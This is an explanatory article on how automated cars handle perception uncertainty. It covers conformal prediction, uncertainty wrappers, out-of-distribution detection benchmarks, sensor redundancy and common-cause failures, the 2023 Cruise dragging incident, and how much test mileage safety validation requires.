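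Rejecting detections to remove mistakes can also remove correct ones. Say the detector produces 100 detections, of which 80 are real cars and 20 are mistakes. A loose threshold might accept 72 real cars and 8 mistakes, so 10% of what reaches the planning software is wrong. A strict one might accept 38 real cars and 2 mistakes, which halves the error share to 5%. But the planner then receives no report of 42 real cars, and driving into one of them could be much worse than braking for a car that isn't there. A threshold that rejects everything would meet any limit on wrong detections, so Patel and Jung report how many correct detections each threshold keeps and call for a second target that limits missed objects.

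### Calibration and conformal prediction

A network's confidence scores are not automatically probabilities. Fraunhofer's *Uncertainties we can rely on* explains that a model is calibrated when its confidence matches its success rate, so if it is 70% confident on average, 70% of its predictions should be right. Many modern networks are overconfident.

Calibration is an average over inputs, so even a well-calibrated component can be overconfident on some of them. Suppose a detector reports 90% confidence for every image, and is right on 95% of clear images and 45% of images with glare. If a tenth of the images have glare, it is right on 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90% of all images. It is perfectly calibrated on this mixture, but its confidence is no lower for images with glare.

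Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) set out the steps in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. Developers take n labelled images that they did not use to train the network and give each a score of 1 minus the probability the network assigned to the true class. For a permitted error rate α, they sort the scores in ascending order and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. For a new image, the set includes every class whose score is no higher than the threshold.

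With 99 images and α = 10%, the position is 90. If the 90th score is 0.6, the set includes every class to which the network gives a probability of at least 40%. An image of a cargo bike that the network rates 50/50 between pedestrian and vehicle gets the set "pedestrian or vehicle", which a planner can treat as a warning. The method works because the new image's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% probability of being among the lowest 90. This holds however bad the network is, although a bad network produces sets too large to be useful.

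The ranking argument holds only if the new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images. It also guarantees coverage only on average, and Angelopoulos and Bates note that with this simple version, the sets tend to contain the right answer too rarely for hard groups of cases and too often for easy ones. The kangaroo that two networks rated 99% "pedestrian" would get a set containing only "pedestrian", and no set could contain the right answer because the networks have no class for it.

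### Choosing a threshold with Learn then Test

Conformal prediction controls how often the prediction set omits the true answer, but a developer may want to limit something else, such as the share of wrong detections among those accepted. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) provides a method for this. The developer chooses a limit α on the error rate and an acceptable probability δ that the limit is exceeded, then tests, for each candidate threshold, the hypothesis that its true error rate exceeds α. A threshold passes if the calibration data would be sufficiently improbable under that hypothesis.

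Testing 100 thresholds instead of one makes it more likely that a bad one passes by chance. Dividing δ by 100 corrects for this but makes every test much harder to pass. Patel and Jung instead test the thresholds in a fixed order, starting with the strictest and stopping at the first failure. They don't need to divide δ, because the procedure can select a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, and the probability of that is at most δ.

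The calibration data must be drawn independently from the distribution the detector will meet in use. Angelopoulos and colleagues also apply the method to flagging unfamiliar inputs, where it limits how often the software flags a familiar one. Developers have data for familiar inputs but no representative sample of unfamiliar ones, so they cannot guarantee in the same way how often the software will detect unfamiliar inputs.

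### A wrapper around the network

Researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering estimate uncertainty outside the network. One reason, given in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty* (Kläs, 2018), is that training tends to discard the information that an image has low resolution, because it does not help the network recognise what is in the image. That information still helps someone judge how far to trust the answer.

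The approach is based on three sources of uncertainty that Kläs had proposed with Anna Maria Vollmer. These describe where an error comes from, whereas Gansch and Adee's kinds describe what the developers know about it. The last column relates the two schemes.

| Source | Example for a network that reads traffic signs | Relation to the three kinds |
|---|---|---|
| **Model fit** | It confuses two similar signs in a good image. | Aleatory for errors that no model could avoid; epistemic for those that more data or a better model would remove |
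| **Data quality** | Rain or dirt on the lens obscures the sign. | Aleatory as to when it happens; epistemic as to how much it raises the error rate |
| **Scope compliance** | The car leaves Germany, where the developers tested it. | Epistemic if developers know the limit; ontological if they never considered it |

An "uncertainty wrapper" is a second, simpler model that treats the network as a black box. It uses a decision tree to sort situations by measurable factors such as rain and darkness. For each branch, developers count the network's errors on separate data and calculate an upper bound on the error rate. If the network made no errors on 1,000 independent images in a branch, the bound at 99.9% confidence would be about 0.7%. The wrapper also checks whether the situation is within the intended scope, for example by comparing the car's GPS position with the borders of Germany.

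In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023), Groß, Kläs and colleagues tested a version of the uncertainty wrapper that uses several images of the same sign. They added nine kinds of disturbance, including haze and motion blur, to German traffic-sign images, in combinations based on weather records. The network misread 7.89% of the images. A majority vote over the images seen so far reduced the error rate to 5.57% on average and to 3.69% by the tenth image. The wrapper also took into account how often the network's answers agreed and how many different answers it had given. It could assign an uncertainty of only 0.72%, at 99.9% confidence, to 65.9% of cases.

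Multiplying the uncertainties of successive images made the estimates far too confident, because the same dirty lens may spoil every image. The 99.9% confidence stated for the bounds is probably also too high, because the bounds came from 392 series of images, each altered in 28 ways, so the samples were not independent.

Groß and colleagues left out the scope check because all their data lay within scope, so their study provides no evidence about the part of the wrapper that matters most for ontological uncertainty. A GPS check works because somebody knew that signs differ between countries. For limits that nobody considered, Kläs suggests novelty detection, which looks for inputs unlike the training data. These limits can also change over time. Germany introduced, changed or abolished more than 40 traffic signs in 2017, so even a car that stayed in the country could end up outside its tested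 scope.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) link such factors to the hazard analysis in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance*. For an automated parking system, they derive the relevant conditions from a fault tree and feed current measurements of light, fog and rain into a Bayesian network, which outputs a level of confidence in the object detector. They also use a program to learn the limits of safe operation from simulations. Under one learned rule, brighter vehicle lighting puts the car outside these limits when the sun is low, so a person should probably review such rules before a car relies on them.

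### Thresholds moved to new conditions

Conformal prediction and Learn then Test require the data in use to resemble the calibration data, but rain and distance change the data. ISO 21448 gives an example of a statistical argument that assumes a single environment. Patel and Jung chose a threshold in one condition and tested it in another.

They trained a separate ensemble on each of two public driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. They used Learn then Test to select thresholds in one condition and then applied them in another, going both ways between near and far cars, clear weather and rain, and the two datasets with their detectors. The target was for at most 1%, 0.1% or 0.01% of accepted detections to be wrong, averaged over frames (single lidar scans). They also tried looser limits of 5% and 10% to see where the test could reach a decision. Each of the 240 results could be "applicable"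 (the error rate in the new condition is within the limit), "not applicable" (it is above the limit) or undecided.

The result depends on what counts as one independent observation. Consecutive nuScenes frames are half a second apart and show the same cars on the same road, so Patel and Jung consider the whole recorded sequence the proper unit. If n independent units contain no errors, the data can show an error rate below α only if (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ. For α = 1% and δ = 5%, selecting a threshold requires 299 sequences, and testing it at the stricter level they use requires another 368. The nuScenes validation set has 150 sequences and KITTI's has 45. With sequences as the unit, the data could not show that any of the three targets was met, or that any was exceeded. Only five of the 240 results were decided, all of them "applicable" at the 10% limit.

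Since a nuScenes sequence lasts about 20 seconds, 667 of them would total less than four hours of recording. Making them independent is harder, because sequences cut from the same drive share the day, the weather and the vehicle. A team would ideally record several hundred separate drives in the rain.

Counting by frame, which overstates the evidence, decided 168 of the 240 results. At the 1% limit, the spatial threshold chosen on nuScenes failed on KITTI in all five random divisions of the data. One change of distance led to failures in one division, and another led to failures in three. Moving from clear weather to rain led to failures only at the looser limits. Transferred thresholds that met the 1% limit kept at most 29% of the correct detections. On nuScenes, requiring three networks to agree had already reduced the cars found to 40% of those the annotators marked. If a threshold keeps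 29% of these, the planner receives about one in nine of the marked cars.

Researchers usually judge an uncertainty score by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong detection has a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For four transfers that led to failures, the values changed as follows:

| Transfer and score | AUROC | Share of all detections that are wrong |
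|---|---|---|
| **Near to far, KITTI, spatial** | 0.915 → 0.845 | 34% → 76% |
| **Near to far, nuScenes, spatial** | 0.729 → 0.655 | 19% → 51% |
| **Clear to rain, nuScenes, existence** | 0.844 → 0.856 | 33% → 42% |
| **nuScenes to KITTI, spatial** | 0.749 → 0.905 | 35% → 55% |

In rain, the AUROC rose slightly, but the average share of accepted detections that were wrong rose from 9% to 17% at the threshold chosen for the 10% limit. AUROC measures only how well the score ranks detections, not how many are wrong. Suppose a threshold always accepts 80% of correct detections and 10% of wrong ones. If 33 of 100 detections are wrong, 3.3 of the 56.9 accepted are wrong, or 5.8%. If 42 are wrong, the share rises to 8.3%, although the ranking is just as good. In the rain recordings, the wrong detections were also distributed differently across the frames, which increased the average further.

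Correct detections typically had a spatial score of 0.23 on nuScenes but 0.12 on KITTI. The nuScenes threshold was therefore too lenient for KITTI, where it accepted about 25% of the wrong detections instead of 8%.

These results come from one type of detector, and the nuScenes networks had only about half the usual training. The rain recordings also differ from the others in location and traffic, so the study does not show that rain caused the failures. But the exact numbers do not affect the study's main lesson that a threshold needs a new test in each condition, even one as familiar as rain.

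### Objects outside the list

Some inputs, unlike rain, are not on the developers' list. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Shafaei, Kugele, Osman and Knoll, 2018) made an early proposal for handling them. A monitor would compare each input with the training data and put the car into a fail-safe mode if the two differed too much. This might happen, for instance, if developers had trained the car on orderly traffic and a customer drove it where traffic is chaotic.

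Many monitors rely on the network's own uncertainty or on an input's distance from the training data in the network's internal representation. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither measures whether an input is unfamiliar. For example, a network may be uncertain about a pedestrian only because the image is blurred, and it may confidently misclassify a kangaroo if it was never trained on one. They find that larger models, epistemic uncertainty scores and training on examples of unusual inputs do not solve the problem.

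Object detectors have a more basic problem, because training teaches them to treat everything outside their classes as background. If a detector draws no box round an unfamiliar object, there is nothing to score. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes*. They compared an ordinary detector, a method called VOS that scores the boxes a detector draws, and their own method, SynOE-OD, on three sets of photographs with unusual objects. For the ordinary detector, they counted every box as a report of an unusual object.

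| Method | RoadObstacle: found / false alarms | RoadAnomaly: found / false alarms | LostAndFound: found / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary detector** | 25.5% / 144 | 60.9% / 6,772 | 28.7% / 3,932 |
| **VOS** | 2.9% / 17 | 39.8% / 2,359 | 17.3% / 921 |
| **SynOE-OD** | 85.2% / 471 | 57.3% / 1,222 | 64.6% / 2,565 |

For SynOE-OD, ChatGPT supplied a list of 90 objects that would be unusual in a street. An image generator added them to ordinary street photographs, and another network checked the results. The researchers then trained a detector with one extra class for all of these objects. It found 474 of the 557 objects in RoadObstacle, with about one false alarm for each. Its score for familiar classes fell by about two points on average, and by 3.5 points for bicycles.

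Twenty of the 90 things also occurred in the test photographs, so the researchers removed them from the training images and trained the detector again. Its average precision, a score out of 100 that combines finding objects with avoiding false alarms, fell by at most 1.5 points. Removing 20 other things instead lowered it by at most 0.5 points. A second detector's score on LostAndFound fell by 3.6 points without the overlapping things and by 4.1 points without the 20 others. So the detectors had learned something more general than the list, which matters for the dispute about tolerance.

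Results vary widely with the sensor and the task. Among methods that label every pixel instead of drawing boxes, the best one listed in *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) reached an average precision of 95 on an early version of RoadAnomaly, which has only 60 images. When set to catch 95% of the unusual pixels, it wrongly flagged 2% of the ordinary ones. Lidar is harder. According to *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), an ordinary ensemble had an AUROC of 0.91 but an average precision of only 7 on a dataset introduced in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (2025). When set to catch 95% of the unusual points, it wrongly flagged 37% of the ordinary ones. If one point in 1,000 were unusual, it would raise about 390 false alarms for every unusual point it found.

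A monitor can also check the first network's output against a second network. In *SAM3-O2D2* (2026), when the detector reports a chair, a general image model searches the same place for a "chair", and the method treats the object as unfamiliar if the model finds none. The method wrongly flagged 5% of familiar objects, and detector errors, such as a wrong class, accounted for 4.73 of those 5 percentage points. Such an alarm may still be useful in a car, since the detection was wrong.

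### Anomalies that somebody chose

All these tests use anomalies that people selected. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that the lidar dataset contains some that occurred in ordinary traffic and others that the researchers placed on the road, such as buckets, chairs and surfboards. The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) reports that the makers of Fishyscapes, another set of street photographs, removed images in which the anomaly was a bike or a child. ChatGPT wrote its list without seeing the test photographs, and more than a fifth of its entries turned up in them. This suggests that test designers and a language model trained on human writing have similar ideas of what is unusual, which surprises on the road may not match.

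The measured detection rate also depends on how people choose the anomalies. SynOE-OD found 85% of the objects in RoadObstacle but only 57% in RoadAnomaly, whose photographs come from the web and include scenes such as a flock of sheep. Neither figure estimates the detection rate on the road. If half of the unlisted objects that a car meets resembled those in RoadObstacle and the other half were of kinds that nobody has tested, the detector would find between 43% and 93% of the total, depending on how many of the untested objects it detected.

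Some benchmarks have further flaws. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) shows that in a common test for object detectors, the images meant to contain only unknown objects also contain people, a known class. The test's usual measures also ignore unknown objects that the detector draws no box around, although missing an object would be the most serious error when driving.

Staged objects also represent only one form of ontological uncertainty. Tests with them do not show whether a monitor would notice a person on the kerb whom the labellers overlooked, or a pedestrian whom the detector misses because of a reflective jacket.

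### Which uncertainties can raise an alarm?

A car can dependably warn of chance disturbances such as glare if it can measure them and its developers have counted the resulting errors over enough separate drives. It can also warn of known gaps in its developers' knowledge that have a measurable limit, such as a national border. If the gap is in the network's training, a high ensemble score is a reason for caution, but the experiments on separating the kinds of uncertainty showed that it does not reliably indicate which kind is present.

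Gansch and Adee doubt that tolerance can cope with ontological uncertainty, which is too strong if they mean that no warning is possible. SynOE-OD found objects that were missing from its training list, because its designers had built in the general idea of a thing that does not belong on the road. The Tempe crash suggests another general signal, since Uber's software kept changing its classification of the same woman. A wrapper like the one by Groß and colleagues, which counts different answers for the same object, might have raised an alarm without any concept of jaywalking, if the tracking software had kept her history. But such an alarm works only if the designers' omission leaves a trace in the data, and no current method guarantees how often it does.

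An experiment could measure how well a monitor detects things that a company's models leave out. The company would first fix its detector, its monitor and the permitted rate of false alarms, and deposit a list of everything its models include. It would then drive recording cars, with safety drivers, in a region it had not studied. Outside reviewers would go through a random sample of the raw recordings and note everything relevant that was missing from the list. They must not start from the alarms, because they would then overlook what the monitor missed. For comparison, they would also note listed objects of similar size, at similar distances and in similar light.

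The main result would be the share of unlisted things that raised an alarm early enough for the car to react. If that share was about as low as the share for the listed objects, Gansch and Adee would be right about warnings, since the monitor would not be responding to what was missing. If it was much higher, in several regions and for different kinds of omission, tolerance could do more than they expect. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor detects at least 90% of unlisted things, the reviewers would need at least 29 independent examples, all of them detected. The reviewers could overlook things too, so the company should add any omissions that accidents or complaints later reveal.

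## Do redundancy and fallback protect against the unforeseen?

An uncertainty score helps only if something in the input or output looks unusual. Redundancy can protect a car even when nothing looks unusual, because another component does the same job in a different way and may get it right. If the components disagree, or the car leaves its design domain, the car can switch to a fallback, a simpler behaviour such as slowing down or stopping.

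### Different sensors and a simple checker

Low sun can blind two identical cameras at once, so diverse redundancy combines sensors with different weaknesses. A camera captures colour and texture but depends on light. A lidar supplies its own light and measures distance precisely, though it returns few points from distant objects. A radar still measures distance when the sun blinds the camera.

These sensors only partly duplicate each other. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by the capabilities and failure conditions it covers, not by the number of sensors. For example, neither lidar nor radar can distinguish a red traffic light from a green one, so a car with a blinded camera has no backup for that task even if its other two sensors work.

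In the simplified version of BMW's design, each of the three channels has its own sensor, its own neural network trained on separate data, and its own check that the car is keeping a safe distance. The car makes an emergency stop only if at least two channels request it, so a single false detection can't stop the car on a motorway.

The production car adds a "comfort channel", which combines all the sensors and does the normal driving. The single-sensor channels check its work, and if at least two of them detect a safety limit violation, the car switches to a safe fallback path. Werling and colleagues compare this with Doer/Checker/Fallback designs. A checker can be much simpler than the component it checks because it only has to determine whether the gap ahead is large enough, not plan a comfortable route through traffic.

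### A common cause in 1 of 10,000 encounters

With independent misses, the three-sensor vote failed in about 1.1 of 100,000 encounters with a pedestrian. Now suppose that in 1 of 10,000 encounters something blinds all three sensors at once, such as mud thrown up by a lorry. The probability of failure becomes

0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.000011 ≈ 0.00011

which is ten times as high. Better sensors would hardly help. Halving every sensor's own miss rate would reduce the total by only about 7%, because nearly all of it now comes from the common cause.

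The team would probably not notice the problem in its tests either. There is a 90% chance that 1,000 test encounters would include no such event. To show with 95% confidence that the common cause is rarer than 1 in 10,000, the team would need about 30,000 encounters without such an event.

### Programs that fail together

Software engineers faced this question decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a vote among the programs' outputs decides the result. A related method compares the outputs of two programs and falls back to a safe state if they differ. Swedish State Railways used this method around Gothenburg, where a mismatch turned the signals red.

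The best-known test of whether such programs fail independently is *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it with each other. Each program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more. Knight and Leveson counted a version as failing a test if any of its 241 output values differed from those of a carefully checked reference program.

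Of the 27 programs, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and in two of the tests eight programs failed at once. Students at different universities made some of the same mistakes. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. Seen from one of the points, the other two may lie in the same direction or in opposite directions, and more than one programmer forgot the second case.

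Knight and Leveson attributed this mistake to a poor understanding of geometry and not to the specification, which others had already used in an earlier experiment. They concluded that voting may improve reliability less than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. They also warned that the result might not apply to other programs.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. The agents came from five systems and wrote in three programming languages, and 48 of their programs passed the initial 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs, across all three languages, calculated the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

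Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But one program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the single-program failures. The other 47 averaged about 173, so most of the gain came from outvoting that one. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, apparently because at least two of their programs contained the same mistake.

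### Learned models and sensor channels

Learned models can share mistakes even when different companies train them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that pairs of language models often choose the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

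A camera and a lidar measure different things, so one might expect their errors to be less alike than those of language models, which all learn from text. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on the same nuScenes scenes and recorded whether each one found each of 187,544 objects. The table is calculated from those results. The expected share is the product of the two miss rates, which is the share of objects both detectors would miss if their misses were independent.

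| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, expected if independent | Both miss, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0–10 m** | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| **10–30 m** | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| **30–50 m** | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| **Over 50 m** | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |
| **All objects** | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |

Distance is one common cause, since both detectors get worse with it. But even within each distance band, both detectors miss the same object more often than they would if their misses were independent, and this excess is largest close to the car, relative to the expected share. Small or partly hidden objects are a likely reason. The miss rates are much higher than a car on the road would have, because the detectors had to place a box accurately in a single scan, while a car can track an object over many scans.

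The second sensor is still worth having. The lidar detector alone missed 39.8% of the objects, and adding the camera reduced this to 31.2%. If the two detectors' misses had been independent, the rate would have fallen to 21.3%, so the camera achieved a little under half of the reduction expected under independence. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes a similar fraction for voting programs and calls it "redundancy effectiveness".

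Other common causes lie between the sensors and the software that combines their data. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes frozen images and delays that corrupt the data before this software receives them. In a calibration fault, the car has a wrong record of where a sensor is mounted or where it points. The car's estimates of objects' positions then shift, although every sensor appears to be working properly.

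### How BMW looks for dependence

Werling and colleagues expect the channels to be only "(mostly) independent". For example, the radar and lidar software both sometimes fail to distinguish stationary objects from the background. If both miss a stopped car, the camera alone cannot trigger the brakes. The team measures each channel's performance on stationary objects separately, because an average over all traffic would hide the problem.

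During factor screening, engineers normally drop conditions that have little effect on a sensor. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* makes an exception for weak factors that influence several channels, because they may matter for the combined risk. The screening also covers influences inside the car, such as errors in its speed estimate. Engineers can add an error to the estimate in recorded data, run the software again and measure how much the detection distance changes. If all three channels use the same speed estimate, an error in it could affect all of them at once.

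This procedure can detect dependence between the sensors only through factors that the experts proposed. If they overlook a common cause, the Bayesian network will lack it, and the simulation will underestimate how often the sensors fail together. A team could check for this by comparing the three sensors' unexplained errors in each test run. If the camera and the radar both do worse than predicted in the same runs, they probably share a cause that is missing from the network.

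### Can one channel make up for what another lacks?

Supporters of diverse redundancy can argue that it works even when nobody has identified the threat in advance. For example, a radar may receive an echo from an overturned trailer even though the camera network has no class for it. Designers only have to choose channels that are unlikely to miss the same things.

Sceptics can reply that channels with different hardware still have much in common. The same company writes the requirements for all of them, including how small an object they may ignore. Separate training data, as in BMW's example, do not help if the labellers all follow the same instructions. If those instructions leave out people sitting on the kerb, the camera and lidar networks may both learn to treat such people as background. Knight and Leveson's students shared neither an employer nor training data, yet their programs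 failed together ten times as often as expected.

The voting rule also matters. If only the radar detects the trailer, a car that requires two channels to agree will not brake, but a car that brakes when any channel requests it will. The any-channel rule would also miss far fewer pedestrians, about 6 in a billion by the earlier calculation, if the misses are independent. However, it would cause more unnecessary braking. If each channel falsely reports an obstacle in 1 of 1,000 situations, the car would brake unnecessarily in about 3 of 1,000 situations, compared with 3 in a million under the two-channel rule.

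Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, show that the choice of voting rule can only change the share of objects a system detects within a fixed range. No vote can recover an object that all the detectors miss, and none of the rules in the paper discards an object that all of them find. In Cao and colleagues' data, leaving false detections aside, the share is 37.8% if both detectors have to agree and 68.8% if one is enough.

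Redundancy is therefore most effective against aleatory uncertainty, provided the chance disturbances affect the channels separately. It also helps with epistemic uncertainty, because the car depends less on any one poorly known miss rate. However, if the channels share the same unknowns, their failures are dependent, as with the two relays. Redundancy works against ontological uncertainty only when the omission leaves enough channels working to satisfy the voting rule.

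To measure how often that happens, a company could record all its channels on the same drives and ask outside reviewers, who do not use its list of classes, to mark every obstacle in the car's path. For listed and unlisted obstacles separately, the reviewers would compare how often the vote failed with how often it would be expected to fail if the channels missed obstacles independently, given each channel's miss rate at that distance and in that light. If the excess of actual over expected failures were no larger for unlisted obstacles, the channels would not be sharing the omissions, and Gansch and Adee's doubts about tolerance would be too strong, whereas a much larger excess would prove the sceptics right.

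Such a study could reveal strong dependence but could not rule out weak dependence. The limit for BMW's half-blocked lane is 5 failures in 10 million encounters, and showing directly that a system meets it would take about 6 million encounters without a failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, similarly argued that no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently at the reliability that life-critical systems need.

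### When stopping is the fallback

A car does not have to identify what went wrong to use a fallback. When BMW's system detects heavy rain, for example, it can slow down, ask the driver to take over, or carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. This manoeuvre ends in a "minimal risk condition", which usually means the car has stopped. A driverless taxi has nobody on board to take over, so it depends more on being able to stop safely.

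*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) argues that the term "minimal risk condition" overstates the safety it provides. The standard that defines the term requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, which need not be the safest option available. A car that stops on a railway crossing or in a smoke-filled tunnel may be in more danger than one that drives on, and a stopped taxi can block a fire engine. Whatever caused the original failure can also impair the fallback. In an example from BMW's framework, a car loses control of its steering on a slippery road and tries to stop, but the same road surface weakens its braking.

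A driverless taxi's fallback of pulling over made an accident worse in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the taxi, which was operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her at about 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it began to pull over with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 6 m at up to 12 km/h.

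Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the cause. Exponent concluded that the taxi had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so it pulled over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. A map error contributed, because the taxi was already in that lane. NHTSA's recall report describes the same weakness, which could appear when a car hits a pedestrian who is low on the ground in front of it. The recall potentially affected 950 vehicles (NHTSA, 2023).

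Cruise described the taxi's collision with the pedestrian as unavoidable. Koopman, who assembled a timeline from the reports Cruise had commissioned, disagrees, because Exponent calculated that the taxi would have avoided her by braking as soon as she entered its lane. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, but the software did not consider where a pedestrian might be if she disappeared from view just after a collision. This was an ontological uncertainty by Gansch and Adee's definition, and it affected the fallback as well as the normal driving.

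The taxi had enough sensors to reveal the problem. A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify them. The software classified the collision using tracking data from just before the impact, when the taxi's own body largely hid her from the lidar. The fallback therefore depended on the same tracking that had already lost track of the pedestrian.

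Two general rules worked even though nobody had foreseen the situation. The taxi braked before the impact because something occupied the space ahead, although it no longer classified the object as a person. Later, when a wheel spun against the trapped pedestrian, the software stopped the taxi because of the abnormal movement. The taxi might otherwise have dragged her up to 30 m. These rules are evidence against the view that tolerance can do almost nothing about ontological uncertainty, though both took effect too late to prevent serious injury.

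Koopman argues that after losing track of a pedestrian who had probably been hit, the taxi should not have moved without approval from Cruise's remote staff. The staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the taxi was already pulling over. Waiting for them would have done little harm on a city street with a 40 km/h speed limit. On a fast road, a car that waits in its lane after every unexplained bump could cause another collision, so developers have to choose the fallback for each part of the design domain.

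## Can the remaining unknowns be forecast before release?

A company must decide whether a car is safe enough to sell, however good the car's fallbacks are. Gansch and Adee base this decision on a forecast of how much uncertainty remains. They regard ontological uncertainty as the main reason validation has a "long tail", meaning a great many kinds of event that are each very rare.

Driving the car and counting collisions is the most direct way to forecast the remaining unknowns. It requires no list of hazards, so it covers even causes nobody has imagined, provided they occur during the test.

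### How far to drive without a collision

Suppose a car may have at most one collision per m kilometres. If collisions happen independently and at a constant rate, a car exactly at this limit drives n kilometres without one with probability

(1 − 1/m)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/m)

The test is convincing only if a car whose event rate is exactly at the limit, 1/m, would rarely pass it. Setting its chance of passing to 5% gives a test length of n = m ln 20, or about 3m. Driving about 3m units without an event therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1/m. For a limit of one collision per 3.85 million km, the test must cover roughly 11.6 million km without a collision. Ten test cars that each drive 100,000 km a year would need almost 12 years.

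The 95% means that a car that only just violates the limit would pass about one such test in 20. Betschinske and colleagues warn against taking a pass to mean that the car is probably safe. ISO 21448 sets no confidence level. Its example uses 67%, which requires only 1.1m, whereas 99% would require 4.6m.

The test also rejects many cars that are safer than required. A car with half the permitted collision rate has a 22% chance of driving 3m without a collision, and a car with a tenth of the permitted rate has a 74% chance. After a collision, the team cannot keep extending the test until the car passes, because each extension gives an unsafe car another chance to pass by luck. The team could decide beforehand to allow one collision, but would then have to drive about 4.7m, or 18 million km in the example.

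Sequential tests let a team check the results continuously and stop when the evidence is strong enough. They help when a few collisions occur, because the team does not have to start again after each one. But they hardly reduce the driving needed when no collisions occur. Betschinske and colleagues calculate that, at 99% confidence, a common sequential test can require less driving than the zero-collision test only if it has a more than 92% chance of rejecting a car that is clearly better than required.

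### An old limit

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft long before cars. A common target in civil aviation is one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Demonstrating this would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than 300,000 years for a single aircraft. In 1993 Butler and Finelli concluded that no test could establish such reliability for software.

In the same year, the software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini expressed the limit as a probability. Suppose an assessor starts with no opinion and treats all failure rates as equally likely. After t hours without a failure, the probability of another s hours without one is t/(t + s). When s = t this is one half, so the assessor would give a system that has run for a year without a failure only an even chance of doing so for another year.

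Berk and colleagues calculated 2 billion hours for the same target, rather than 3 billion, because they used Jeffreys' prior, which gives more weight to failure rates near zero. Betschinske and colleagues object that a team without prior knowledge should not favour low rates, and they would not accept a shorter test for this reason alone.

In a 2016 report for RAND, a US research institute, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the reasoning to automated cars. Road crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States in 2013, about 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show that their death rate is no higher, automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, because a difference that small can be distinguished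 from chance only after about 100 deaths.

### What current mileage can show

Fleets have since driven enough miles for some of these comparisons. Waymo had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025, and the total has risen since. The US traffic death rate in 2024 was about 1.2 per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive roughly 250 million miles without a death to show a lower rate.

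Less severe crashes happen more often, so measuring their rate takes fewer miles. Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine, reported a Waymo study that found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious or worse injuries. Waymo called the result statistically significant but cautioned that it rests on a small number of events. If, for example, human drivers would have had 13 such crashes over the same distance and the fleet had two, the reduction would be 85%, but the 95% interval would run from about 44% to 98%.

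Such a record also comes too late for the decision to release the first cars. The company can use the record for later releases only if it argues that the new software is at least as good as the old and that the cars will drive in similar conditions.

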